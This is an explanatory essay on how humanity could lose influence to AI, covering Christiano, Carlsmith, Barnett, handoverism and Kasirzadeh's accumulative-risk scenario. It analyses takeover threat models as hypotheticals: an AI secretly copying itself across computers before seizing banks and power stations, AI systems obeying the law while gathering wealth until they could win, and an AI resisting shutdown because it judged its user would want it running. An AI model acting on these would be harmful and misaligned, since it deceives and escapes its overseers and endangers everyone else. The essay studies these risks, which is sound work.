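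People can also lose influence by passing it on to somebody who wants something else. A sixteenth-century noble with exact wishes for the future could not make later generations carry them out. Christiano was about ten times less worried about this than about other changes in values, partly because later generations may know better. He was more concerned that, even after researchers had solved alignment, people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

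An actor that doesn't mind losing everything can use methods that others avoid. For example, a technology with a 1 percent chance each year of destroying the world has about a 39 percent chance of doing so within 50 years, so anyone who wanted the world to survive would hesitate to use it, however profitable it was. Christiano isn't very worried about such gambles, because an actor willing to destroy the world could do it more easily on purpose. His list also includes the odd possibility that civilizations like ours matter partly through simulations of them, but he sees no obvious reason why that would favour either side.

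### Dai's objection about long-term planning

Christiano hoped to build AI that respects its user's short-term preferences, including the wish to stay in control. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, thought Christiano had missed a deeper problem. Users make mistakes about what will help them in the long run, he argued, and an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that plans far ahead for a goal of its own.

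He gave the example of a person playing chess against a superhuman AI. The person may know that the AI is taking up better positions, but can't do anything about it except let another AI choose all the moves. That second AI would have to play to win, ignoring the person's ideas about how to play.

Christiano replied that Dai had taken "short-term preferences" too narrowly. He meant requests like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", rather than instructions such as starting a car company because cars are profitable. An AI given that request could use everything an unaligned AI knows about which resources are worth having, and leave the user to decide later what to do with them. If the user would agree that rivals were gathering more useful resources, the AI would serve the user better by gathering them too.

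Dai answered that Christiano's earlier essays described much narrower preferences, such as wanting an appointment scheduled or a bug fixed. He suspected Christiano of relying on narrow preferences to argue that the AI was safe and on broad ones to argue that it could compete. Christiano said the narrow versions were only components for training, and that by preferences he meant what users would prefer if they thought carefully. Dai pointed out that such an AI might resist being switched off if it decided that its user, after enough thought, would want it to keep running. Christiano accepted that developers might want to make AI accept correction in every case, even when users wouldn't want that on reflection.

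Christiano's reply deals with the chess example, since a user can ask an AI to win and still decide what to do with the prize. But the tension remains, because relying more on its own judgement of what the user would want lets an AI compete better and also makes it harder for the user to notice when that judgement is wrong.

### How much of the assumption survives

Christiano concluded that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough that researchers can act as if it were, then study the exceptions. Byrnes thinks much the same list shows that it is more or less totally false. They disagree partly because they want different things from the assumption. Christiano wants a target for alignment research: building AI that gains flexible influence as effectively as any unaligned AI could. The assumption works well for that purpose but is much weaker as a forecast, because a single successful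 attack on human survival would make the other 99 percent worthless.

People with 99 percent of resources would also have better options than copying each of the AI's moves. Christiano notes that a majority can stop a minority from doing harm. For example, the majority could switch off the computers an unaligned AI runs on, if it found them in time.

### What Carlsmith asks once alignment is solved

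Carlsmith accepts that people will eventually be far worse than machines at almost every kind of work, but he doesn't think human values must therefore lose. He distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and the things people value. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the labour, the parents' care directs it, and the children are what the parents value. In the same way, AI systems could earn money and fight wars for people who did neither. Carlsmith finds this picture strange in many ways, but it shows how people could keep their share of the future after losing their jobs.

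AI safety researchers call the extra cost of making an AI aligned an "alignment tax". Solving alignment would remove the cost of getting an AI to pursue the values its developers chose, but not any handicap that came from the values themselves. For example, an AI that refuses to lie may lose to one that lies, however well its developers aligned it. Carlsmith thinks this handicap is the cleanest explanation of why gradual disempowerment still seems frightening to people who imagine alignment solved.

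Some contests leave everyone worse off. Suppose two rivals each have 100 units of resources and each spends 40 on weapons out of fear of the other. Neither gains an advantage, and each has 60 left. If they agreed to spend 10 each, neither would be in more danger and each would have 90 left. People could make this agreement even with an AI that wanted paperclips, because both sides would rather use the resources for something other than weapons. Carlsmith is optimistic about such cases because everyone wants the agreement and better technology may make promises easier to trust.

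### Values that only want to expand

Carlsmith's hardest case is a group that cares only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. An agreement not to race can't help against such a rival, because racing is what it wants. Carlsmith calls these values "locust-like", though he told his audience he regretted the name and suggested "power maximizer" instead.

A group that cares only about expanding might burn the whole of each galaxy it reaches to travel perhaps 1 percent faster to the next. A paperclip maximizer would rather turn the galaxy into paperclips, so it would agree with people not to burn galaxies for speed. The expansion-only group has no reason to agree, because it wants to burn the resources. People could match its speed by burning galaxies too, but they would then have little left for anything else.

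One percent sounds too small to matter, but it could decide who gets almost everything. Imagine that people and an expansion-only group set out in all directions at the same moment, from stars ten light years apart, and the group travels 1 percent faster. If *d* is the distance between the starting points and *k* is the ratio of the speeds, people arrive first only inside a sphere with this radius:

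radius = *kd* / (*k*² − 1) = 1.01 × 10 / (1.01² − 1) ≈ 500 light years

The sphere is about 1,000 light years across, roughly a hundredth of the width of the Milky Way. The faster group reaches everything outside it first. A head start would help only for a while. At close to the speed of light, a group that left a thousand years late but travelled 1 percent faster would catch up after about 100,000 years, and most of the universe would still be ahead of both groups.

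The speed of light limits this advantage. Ships already at 99.9 percent of it can't go more than about 0.1 percent faster, however much fuel they burn. With a gap of 0.1 percent, people's sphere would be about 10,000 light years across and have a thousand times the volume. If both sides could get close enough to the limit without burning galaxies, the wasteful strategy would gain almost nothing. Carlsmith says some people he knows are optimistic partly for this reason, but he doesn't claim to know the physics well enough to judge.

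### Whether competition would produce such values

Carlsmith admits that his example is "a little cheat-sy", since he is free to choose whichever rival would do best against good values. Real competition might never produce a group that wanted only to expand. But he expects some pressure in that direction, because groups that value power a little for its own sake may gain more of it than groups that don't. People with good values could also be at a disadvantage if they refused to exploit others or insisted on thinking carefully before acting, while a rival did neither.

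He also doubts that the success of liberal democracies offers much reassurance. They have done well for about a hundred years, in competition with a few other systems. Those few, even with democracy included, are a small sample of the political systems that might exist, particularly once AI can do the work.

Beren Millidge is more hopeful in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026). He argues that kindness, friendship and anger at cheats evolved through fierce competition, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't. Many competing AI systems might develop similar values for the same reason. He also notes that a power stronger than any single rival can still be much weaker than all its rivals combined. If one of ten equal powers grew to twice the strength of any other, the other nine together would still be more than four times as strong as it.

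Millidge lists conditions for this, including roughly equal power, repeated dealings and the ability to remember who cheated. AI systems might not meet them. They might merge instead of trading, or calculate when cheating would benefit them instead of following a rule against it. The number of competitors may matter too. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Liam Patell argued at the workshop that competition between states can preserve citizens' welfare under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete.

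Millidge's argument applies best to a rival that its neighbours can see and reach. Coalitions could contain an expansion-only group on a single planet, where everybody would notice it growing, but they would do less well against one already moving away at nearly the speed of light. People would also need power to belong to such a coalition. As one reader of his talk pointed out, humans cooperate with one another and still treat most other animals badly.

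### Whether defence is easier than attack in space

If defence is much easier than attack, people could keep whatever they reached first, and an expansion-only rival would have to go elsewhere. A reader of Carlsmith's talk thinks there is about an 80 percent chance that defence is that much easier. On that view, letting expansion-only groups compete freely loses about 20 percent of the future's value in expectation, because everything is lost if attack is easier and nothing is lost otherwise.

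In *War in space*, Wiblin describes Millidge's more detailed analysis of a war between two civilizations that each use all the energy of their own galaxy. The attacker could combine lasers from across its galaxy into a beam of 10^35 watts, enough to blow the Earth apart in about a millisecond. The beam would arrive without warning, but it would take 2.5 million years to reach us from the Andromeda galaxy. The attacker would also have to aim using a picture of the target that was already 2.5 million years old. A defender who lived in billions of moving habitats, instead of around stars, would be almost impossible to hit.

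The attacker could also launch objects at nearly the speed of light and steer them as they approached. The defender could use lasers to blind the objects' sensors or push the objects slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching them. Invasion fleets would do even worse because they have to slow down. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), an invading ship can't count on finding anything at its destination to help it brake, so it must carry its own braking fuel, which the attacker also has to accelerate. If stopping one ton of ship takes nine tons of fuel, the attacker must launch ten tons for every ton that arrives.

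Gwern is more pessimistic in *Colder War*, arguing that a solar system's defenders wouldn't see ships approaching at a large fraction of the speed of light until it was too late. The two views are easier to reconcile than they look, because warning time depends on distance. The light from a launch reaches the defender a little before the weapon does, and the table gives the time between the two.

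| Distance | Weapon at 90% of light speed | At 99% | At 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 light hours (Neptune to the Sun) | 27 minutes | 2 minutes | 14 seconds |
| 10 light years (a nearby star) | 13 months | 5 weeks | 4 days |
| 2.5 million light years (Andromeda) | 280,000 years | 25,000 years | 2,500 years |

The case for defence is therefore strong between galaxies, much weaker between neighbouring stars, and weakest inside the solar system, where any contest between people and AI would begin. Wiblin himself says that only an advanced, widely scattered civilization would have this advantage, and that people today live on one planet with a predictable orbit.

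An AI that built solar collectors around the Sun could eventually have vastly more energy than anyone on Earth, which receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. One reader of *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be* expected an AI on Earth to have the advantage over one in space at first, because a cheap projectile could wreck a huge structure. Defenders would have to act while the collectors were still small.

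Even a strong defensive advantage wouldn't help people win the race to settle space. Wiblin concludes that whoever reaches a galaxy first will probably keep it, so the relatively brief period of settlement would decide nearly everything. That makes a small advantage in speed more valuable. If people reached only half of the available galaxies before their rivals, an 80 percent chance of successful defence would leave them with an expected 40 percent of the total. The reader who gave the 80 percent estimate also mentioned this race as a separate problem, since it would put anyone who stopped to reflect at a disadvantage.

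The same reader raised the possibility of vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The reader estimated a chance of around 40 percent that somebody could trigger it. If triggering it is possible, even a tiny group could ruin the future for everyone, and defending individual galaxies would be useless. The estimate that free competition would lose 20 percent does not cover this danger or the race.

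### The danger of restraining competition

The obvious remedy is to stop expansion-only groups from forming or from growing large enough to matter. Carlsmith mentions bans on creating AI systems that value only expansion, and enforced limits on settling space, reproduction, new technology and military strength. He compares these measures to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

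Enforcement would have to be extremely reliable. If inspectors stop 99.9 percent of illegal launches and people attempt a thousand, the chance that none gets through is only about 37 percent. A single successful launch might be enough to defeat the ban if its descendants travelled even slightly faster than everyone else. The enforcers would need to watch every place that could build a starship and be strong enough to overrule whoever lived there.

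A strong central power could easily become a worse problem than the one it was meant to solve. It might turn into a tyranny, or an incompetent monopoly that stops anyone from trying something new. People who support strong central control usually imagine that it will share their values, but it may not. With AI to enforce its rules, it could also be very hard to remove, which would make lock-in more likely.

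Some people would accept this risk much earlier, to stop the spread of dangerous AI on Earth. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* expresses the hope that whoever controls the first aligned AGI will declare a worldwide moratorium on building others, enforce it with as little force as possible and share the benefits widely. The plan also depends on handing power to an AI with good values of its own before someone ruthless takes over and creates a permanent dystopia. A few people would control the whole world for a time, and only their own restraint would make them give up that control.

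A member of Carlsmith's audience proposed a narrower restriction, banning only values that aim solely at expansion. Carlsmith agreed that this would help if no other values had a dangerous advantage, but someone would have to check them all. Another audience member asked whether a civilization that had restrained itself would lose to aliens that hadn't. Carlsmith accepted that it would probably lose or be drawn into an arms race, but guessed that life is so rare that no aliens are within reach.

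Overall, he thinks the best futures would need a good deal of restraint on competition, despite the dangers. How long the restraint would have to last depends partly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in war. If defenders do, a new group bent only on expansion would find every nearby star already taken and well guarded, so the restraint could end once people had finished settling space. Wiblin expects settlement to take a few million years, several hundred times as long as recorded history.

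## What could become of people, and how the outcomes compare in value

People who lost their share of influence might die out, or they might live more comfortably than anyone does today. They might also choose to give power to AI systems they trusted. Losing influence in the same way can lead to different outcomes, depending on what happens next.

| End state | How it could come about | What else would have to happen |
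|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI takes over suddenly, or people slowly lose what they need to live | Something kills every last group of survivors |
| Poverty without influence | People lose their wages and political leverage | They lose their property too, and nobody supports them |
| Comfort without influence | The same losses, or a takeover by AI that cares a little about people | Somebody keeps honouring people's property or pensions |
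| Rule by a few people | A company or state gains a decisive advantage, or a ruler stops needing soldiers and taxpayers | The AI systems stay loyal to those few |
| Shared rule | AI systems gain property and legal rights while people keep theirs | Neither side becomes both able and willing to take everything |
| Willing handover | People choose to put AI in charge | The AI really is aligned |

People could survive an AI takeover. Elon Musk expects them to become "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives, according to a news report quoted in *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026). By contrast, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call human extinction the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025, *The Problem*). These forecasts differ over whether the AI would have any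 reason to keep people alive, and the speed of the takeover doesn't settle that.

Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview with Davidson, describes three ways a few people could come to rule. AI systems might be openly loyal to one leader or secretly loyal to someone, or a small group might have exclusive access to the best systems. The podcast puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10 percent over 30 years. Solving alignment could make rule by a few more likely, because such rulers need AI that obeys them.

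### What makes a loss permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes three ways humanity could permanently lose its future: extinction, a collapse of civilization that survivors can never reverse, and permanent disempowerment. Evidence for one isn't evidence for another, because a disaster that destroyed every government could still leave farmers and fishermen alive, and a rich and healthy population could be permanently powerless.

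To show that disempowerment is permanent, one has to explain why people no longer have any realistic way to regain influence. Showing that they have had very little influence, even for fifty years, isn't enough, because they might still be able to vote the arrangement out, replace the AI systems or train officials to do the work again. The paper also warns against treating a low estimated chance of recovery as proof that recovery is impossible.

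The paper splits the total risk into two parts:

total risk = (chance of a catastrophe × chance that people lose the future for good as a result) + chance that they lose it without a catastrophe

The paper gives no estimates, but suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent and one catastrophe in five would permanently end people's influence over the future. The chance of losing that influence through a catastrophe is then 2 percent. If there is also a 5 percent chance of losing it permanently without a catastrophe, the total risk is 7 percent, and an assessment that considered only catastrophes would miss most of it.

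### From lost influence to extinction

Kulveit and colleagues argue that disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction, because people need a substantial share of the world's resources to live well. This might happen through competition for farmland. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person, which would supply roughly 20 kilowatts on average if covered with solar panels. A person's food supplies about 0.12 kilowatts. If an AI company could pay one cent per kilowatt-hour for the use of the land, after paying for the panels, it would offer about $1,750 a year for the land that feeds one person, which someone with no wages or savings couldn't match.

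Solar panels on all the world's cropland would produce about eight times as much energy as the world now uses. Demand would take 70 years to grow that much at 3 percent a year, but only eight years at 30 percent. Even then, companies would probably cover deserts first, since desert land is sunny and cheap.

Rising land prices would also make landowners richer. If people still owned even 1 percent of the world's cropland and the law protected their ownership, that land could feed around 80 million people at today's yields. Competition for land could starve people who owned nothing, but it wouldn't cause extinction unless the owners also lost their land or could no longer live on it.

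Pollution could kill people even if their property rights were respected. Nobody owns the atmosphere, so a family with a secure title to its farm would still die if industry used up the oxygen, as it does in Critch's story. War among AI systems might kill people who weren't targets. An AI might also kill people deliberately because they could switch it off or build a rival, though this motive weakens as people become more helpless.

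A much larger economy could keep people alive with a tiny share of its output. If output grew a millionfold, 0.01 percent of it would be a hundred times as much as the whole world produces today. AI systems that cared about people even slightly could easily spare that much. Extinction is therefore most likely if AI systems don't care about people at all, or if people die before the economy gets that rich.

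### Whether the law would protect people

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, expects AI systems to leave people's property alone even when they could take it. He imagines AI systems that own property and sell their labour. An AI that wanted only paperclips could work for people and spend its wages on paperclips, so it could be a reliable employee without sharing any of its employer's values. People would live on investments and pensions, as retired people do now.

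Barnett gives several reasons why such systems wouldn't rob people. A plot to take over the world might fail, and each ally it needed would make a leak more likely. War also destroys things that both sides could have traded. A very capable AI could get rich honestly, and it would want secure property rights to protect its own wealth from other AI systems. Every AI will also become obsolete when better ones arrive, which Barnett compares to growing old. People over 80 couldn't defend their savings by force, but young people don't take those savings, partly because they expect to be old themselves.

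Critics reply that laws protect the weak only while the strong need those laws. One asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitats. Another saw little reason for AI systems that could win together to share the world with people rather than divide it among themselves. Until they were strong enough to win, they could obey the law while gathering money and trust. A third compared people to flies and suggested that cities might be worth more as raw materials than their inhabitants would be as workers.

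How much AI systems would gain by robbing people depends on how much people still own.

| AI systems' share of all wealth | How much richer they would get by taking the rest |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 90% | 11% |
| 99% | 1% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% |

Suppose that seizing all of people's property would cost AI systems 5 percent of their own wealth, through fighting and broken contracts. The AI systems would gain from doing this if they already owned 90 percent of all wealth, but lose if they owned 99 percent. The most dangerous time might therefore come soon after AI systems became able to win, while people still owned a lot. But the cost of seizing people's property would probably also fall as people got weaker, and if it fell to almost nothing, even the last 0.01 percent would be worth taking.

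Expecting to become obsolete may not give AI systems a reason to protect people's property. An AI that could pass its aims on to its successors wouldn't mind if they took its property. AI systems could also protect one another's property and exclude people, as slave-owning societies carefully enforced property rights among free citizens but denied them to slaves.

Barnett is right that powerful systems with different aims don't automatically gain by stealing. His argument is strongest if there are many AI systems with conflicting aims that all rely on the same courts for protection from one another. It is much weaker if most of them are copies of one model, since copies could trust one another without courts.

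### Which outcomes count as bad

Suppose AI systems obey the law and end up owning 99.99 percent of everything, while every person is far richer than today. Barnett and one of his critics could agree on every fact about this future and still disagree about its value. Barnett thinks calling it a catastrophe would be misleading. The critic said that about 95 percent of what they cared about was how civilization used the resources of space, so losing control of those resources peacefully would be roughly as bad as losing control of them by force.

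In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett considers three moral views. Total utilitarianism adds up the welfare of all beings, human or not, including those who don't exist yet. A second view, which he calls "human species preservationism", gives special weight to the survival of humanity. A third is concerned with people who are alive now or soon will be. The table adds a fourth view, that people should govern themselves.

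| Moral view | Extinction, followed by a thriving AI civilization | Comfort without influence |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Possibly very good | Depends mostly on how AI systems fare |
| Species preservation | Terrible | Acceptable if humanity is safe |
| People alive now | Terrible | Very good |
| Self-government | Terrible | Bad |

These views also differ on how much delay is acceptable. According to Barnett, a species preservationist could accept postponing a cure for ageing by 100 years if this lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. For the eight billion people alive now, a one-point reduction would save 80 million lives in expectation, but nearly all eight billion would die during the delay. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI could prevent every death, saving 80 million lives would justify a delay of only about 16 months. Counting future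 generations as well could justify the 100-year delay.

Barnett finds the first and third views more convincing than the second, which he considers prejudiced in favour of one species. That is a large part of why he doesn't support slowing AI down. He still thinks alignment is worth working on, since aligned AI would do more for people alive now.

### Whether an unaligned AI could be a worthy successor

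Barnett also argues that a peaceful, gradual loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. European aristocrats lost influence during the Industrial Revolution, but many still got richer, and most other people eventually became much better off. If AI systems have interests that matter morally, their gains should count too. He compares AI systems to children, who grow up and pursue goals their parents didn't choose.

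The aristocrats are a mixed precedent. In Britain they mostly kept their estates for generations, while revolutionaries in France and Russia took the property of many aristocrats and killed some of them. Even those who lost everything could still work for a living, but people competing with AI might not be able to.

The comparison also assumes that AI systems would have lives that can go well or badly. Barnett thinks they probably would. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, though their last common ancestor was a very simple worm that lived more than 500 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in each, it may not be especially rare. Several leading theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and computers could process information in the same way. Barnett sees little reason to expect aligned systems to be more conscious than unaligned ones,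 because developers would train both largely on human writing.

In his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, Christiano separated the question of whether an AI can suffer or be happy from the question of whether its goals would be good to achieve. A conscious AI might still fill the universe with something worthless. He thought an AI's goals would matter far more in the long run than its own experiences, because the goals would determine what happened to everything else. He thought an automated PepsiCo spreading through space in pursuit of something like profit was just as realistic as a civilization of artistic machine descendants.

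Christiano described an unaligned AI that he might be glad to hand the universe to. People would simulate Earth until evolution produced an intelligent civilization, then give its members control of the real world when they were almost as advanced as people are now. Christiano called the plan implausible but thought something like the golden rule supported it, since people might want the same treatment if they were in the simulation. People could first test whether the civilization would be equally generous to others. One reader replied that predicting how aliens would behave once they had power might be about as hard as alignment. Christiano still preferred aligned AI, but he guessed that the most important question in moral philosophy was which AI systems would be good successors.

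He and Barnett disagree about how much good would come about by accident. Barnett expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. Few people are total utilitarians, and when people create other conscious creatures, it is usually for some other purpose, such as meat. He therefore thinks the number of conscious AI systems would depend mainly on whether they were cheaper to use than unconscious ones, whoever was in charge. One critic replied that most future beings would exist for reasons that aren't economic, and that people would become more altruistic if they thought carefully about what they wanted.

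A small deliberate effort to create good lives could matter more than everything else if, for example, resources spent on it produce 1,000 times as much value as the same resources produce as a by-product of other uses.

| Share of resources spent on creating good lives | Average value |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 0.1% | 2 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 10% | 101 |

If people spent 1 percent of their resources on creating good lives and AI systems spent nothing, a human-led future would be eleven times as good as an AI-led one. If AI systems spent 10 percent instead, the AI-led future would be about nine times as good as the human-led one. Barnett thinks AI systems might well be more utilitarian than people, since they would learn moral concepts from human writing and might care less about preserving wild nature. But AI systems could learn a moral concept without caring about it, and nobody knows what share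 of its resources either civilization would spend on creating good lives.

An AI-led future could also be worse than an empty universe. An AI that didn't care about suffering might build huge numbers of workers that felt pain, if pain was an efficient way to control their behaviour. Pain seems to have evolved for that purpose many times. An AI that valued only expansion would have no reason to look for a kinder method unless it used fewer resources.

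People's own values may not be a reliable standard either. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad write that it is far from obvious that AI should follow human preferences, since some people are sadists. That is a good reason not to align AI with whatever any given person wants, but it hardly justifies accepting whatever aims a failed training run produces.

Evidence cannot settle some parts of this dispute, such as whether satisfying an unconscious machine's preferences has value in itself, or whether humanity matters more than a happier species that replaced it. Other parts are factual, such as how much effort an AI civilization would put into creating good lives. Whether AI systems are conscious also seems to be a factual question, though nobody yet knows how to test it.

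### Whether people should hand over power willingly

Even someone who rejects unaligned successors might want to put *aligned* AI in charge. In 2026 this idea became known as handoverism. Davidson thinks such AI might govern better than people do, and argues that refusing to hand over power to it could be a grave mistake. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, as saying that he would rather let a godlike and fully aligned AI choose humanity's direction. Alexander suggests telling it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

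Teslo, a scientist and writer, finds this vision closer to a dystopia. People would be the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilization they no longer directed. She doesn't see what democracy would mean in such a civilization, or when most of humanity would have agreed to live in one. An employee at a leading AI company told her that he didn't want this outcome but couldn't see any other once superintelligence existed.

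Kulveit and colleagues value self-government mainly as protection, which people would need less if they had very good evidence that AI would keep treating them well. Teslo also values people's ability to decide their own future for its own sake, and no such evidence would make up for losing it. Someone who agrees with her could still accept a handover to AI that most people had voted for and could later undo, but not one that a company arranged for them.

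The factual side of the dispute depends partly on how risky it is for humans to stay in charge. Suppose human leaders have a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster that aligned AI would prevent, and handing over now has a 10 percent chance of being an equally bad mistake because the AI only seems aligned. Refusing to hand over is then the riskier choice if people would stay in charge for more than about 105 years. But if ten years of research would halve the chance of a mistaken handover, waiting would add about 1 percentage point of risk from human leaders and remove 5 points of risk from the handover. On these numbers, Davidson would be right that refusing forever is a mistake, but handing over immediately would also be a mistake.

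Refusing might also wrong the AI systems. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if developers create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to keep people safe from them without mistreating them. For example, developers might have to confine a system or change its goals before they know whether it is dangerous, and it would be wrong to do either to an innocent person. Developers could avoid this conflict by not building such systems, if they knew how to recognize them.

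In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) reports Teslo's guess that 30 to 40 percent of people in AI safety support a handover, and adds that the idea is extremely unpopular with the public. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has denied that he or his company supports it. Williams doubts the denial because of Amodei's writing and statements by other Anthropic leaders, while Mowshowitz finds it consistent with everything he knows Amodei has said in public.

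Rejecting a handover is easier than finding a stable alternative. Mowshowitz reports that Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wants people to keep control by using aligned AI to monitor misaligned AI and stay ahead of it. This would require a limit on how fast AI improves, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Mowshowitz thinks that, except for not building superintelligence, every alternative he has seen is worse than a handover or would not last long.

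Alexander would hand over power only after "we" had determined "to our own satisfaction" that the AI was fully aligned. He and Teslo could agree about the evidence and still disagree about who counts as "we". For example, the staff of an AI company might be satisfied years before most voters.

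## How the two routes differ in warning, reversibility and remedy

Voters who object to handing power to AI might have decades to stop it or only a few days, depending on how it happens. The table compares a takeover by someone with a decisive advantage with a gradual loss of influence.

| | Decisive advantage | Gradual loss of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | One company, state, coalition or AI system | Millions of firms, officials and customers |
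| Whether anyone intends the result | Whoever takes control does | Nobody has to |
| What people can observe beforehand | Leads in capability, secret projects, early attempts at deception | Falling wage shares, delegated decisions, lost skills |
| Point of no return | When nobody can stop the leader any more, probably before it acts | When people can no longer take back what they delegated, perhaps without any visible event |
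| Who loses | Everyone outside the winning group, or everyone if an AI wins | Workers and ordinary voters first, then perhaps owners and officials |
| Whether aligning each AI with its user is enough | It prevents a takeover by AI but not by people | Researchers disagree |

### Who acts, and what others can see

A takeover is a deliberate act, so people can try to stop whoever is responsible. Police can investigate a general who plans a coup with AI soldiers, and engineers can switch off an AI system that copies itself without permission. But nobody commits a crime when a hospital lets AI schedule its operations or a bank lets AI approve its loans. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that such choices can each be reasonable but together weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions and change objectives.

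The signs of a coming takeover would be clearer than those of a gradual shift in power, but easier to hide. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers at leading AI companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep more of the best coding and research systems for internal use. If they are right, it will become harder to tell from public test scores how far ahead the leading developer is.

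Much of the evidence of a gradual loss is public but hard to interpret. Labour's share of income, for example, can fall because of AI, weaker unions or foreign competition. Fujimoto and Benz warn that people may not notice small losses of control over military AI until they have given up their authority.

Aligning every AI system with its user would prevent a takeover by AI, but it would also give a would-be dictator a more obedient army. Preventing a takeover by people therefore requires AI systems that refuse some of their users' orders. Kulveit and colleagues think that in the gradual case, the economy and the state could stop serving people even if each system did what its user asked. Davidson thinks a few people would still be in charge. If so, the gradual route would end much like a human takeover, even if nobody had planned it.

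### When it becomes too late

A takeover can become irreversible before anyone notices it. Suppose an AI system secretly copies itself to thousands of computers around the world on Monday, then seizes banks and power stations on Friday. If nobody could have found and removed all the copies after Monday, the takeover became irreversible that day, four days before the attack.

An electricity grid gives a slower example. Suppose a country has 1,000 engineers who could run its grid without AI. Each year, 4% of those remaining retire, and nobody replaces them because AI does the work. If running the grid without AI takes 400 engineers, the country can no longer do it after about 22 years, though there is no power cut or other unusual event that year.

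Even then, the country could recover by training new engineers, perhaps with AI teachers. The loss would be permanent only if something also stopped the country from rebuilding its skills. The AI systems might resist, their owners might block the retraining, or a rival might attack during it.

People can reverse a gradual loss of power at many stages, but this gets harder as they delegate more. Training a few hundred engineers is much easier than rebuilding a civil service and an army. After a successful takeover, people would mostly have to hope that the winner gave power back or lost it.

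### How dependence makes a takeover easier

Skorburg argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* (2026) that AI agents are still too unreliable for a sudden takeover, but the work of making them reliable brings a slower danger. The essay compares these agents with Waymo's driverless taxis, which started in suburban Phoenix, where the roads are new and the weather is sunny. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver and had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads.

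Skorburg expects that most attempts to make AI agents reliable will involve rebuilding human work around them, and worries more about this than about an AI rebellion. But the rebuilding could also make a rebellion easier, since whoever controls the agents would control any office that can't run without them. The agents' unreliability also offers limited protection, because an attacker that can try many times may need to succeed only once.

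The risk of a successful coup can grow from modest to large as a state replaces its soldiers and officials with AI. Suppose somebody attempts a coup once every 20 years on average. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, the risk of a successful coup within 20 years is about 5 percent. If AI runs the army and each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, the risk over the same period is about 40 percent. Equally skilled plotters could succeed more often because fewer people would be in a position to refuse their orders.

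Dependence on AI would also make Christiano's correlated automation failures more damaging, even if nobody was plotting. And a takeover could lead to a gradual loss of human control. A small group that seized a state would have few loyal people to run it, so the group might leave more and more to AI until its members no longer understood what their government was doing.

### Kasirzadeh's scenario of converging harms

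Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, draws a related distinction. Under her decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt disaster that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which no single emission matters much.

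Her example is set in 2040 and is called "perfect storm MISTER", for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalized propaganda make sensible public debate nearly impossible. People censor themselves because they expect surveillance, and criminals break into networks through household devices.

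An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets crash and people riot. Years of propaganda have left them too distrustful to cooperate, and AI errors that used to be minor now disrupt hospitals and communications. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society not already weakened in these ways might have recovered from the same cyberattack within weeks.

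Kasirzadeh's scenario differs from the future that Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which the economy and the state may work better than ever but stop depending on people. People would have more warning in Kasirzadeh's scenario, since it begins with harms they already complain about. It also doesn't require AI systems that can replace people in nearly every role.

Kasirzadeh's scenario explains how a collapse could spread much better than it explains why the damage would be permanent. She considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She answers that today's world is far more connected, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic as a local crisis that spread everywhere. But societies recovered from the pandemic, and she doesn't explain as well what would stop the survivors of a collapse from rebuilding.

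### Whether people would resist

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback, in which each harm makes the next one worse, and leave out feedback that slows the process, such as strikes, new laws and revolts. He thinks Kasirzadeh treats people as fairly passive while society slides towards disaster, and that Kulveit and colleagues do the same.

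A simple model shows how much the rate of repair could matter. Suppose AI adds 5 points of damage to society each year, and society collapses at 40 points. If people repair a tenth of the existing damage each year, the total passes 40 in the sixteenth year. If they repair a fifth, it levels off at 25. A scenario that includes the damage but not the repairs will always end in collapse.

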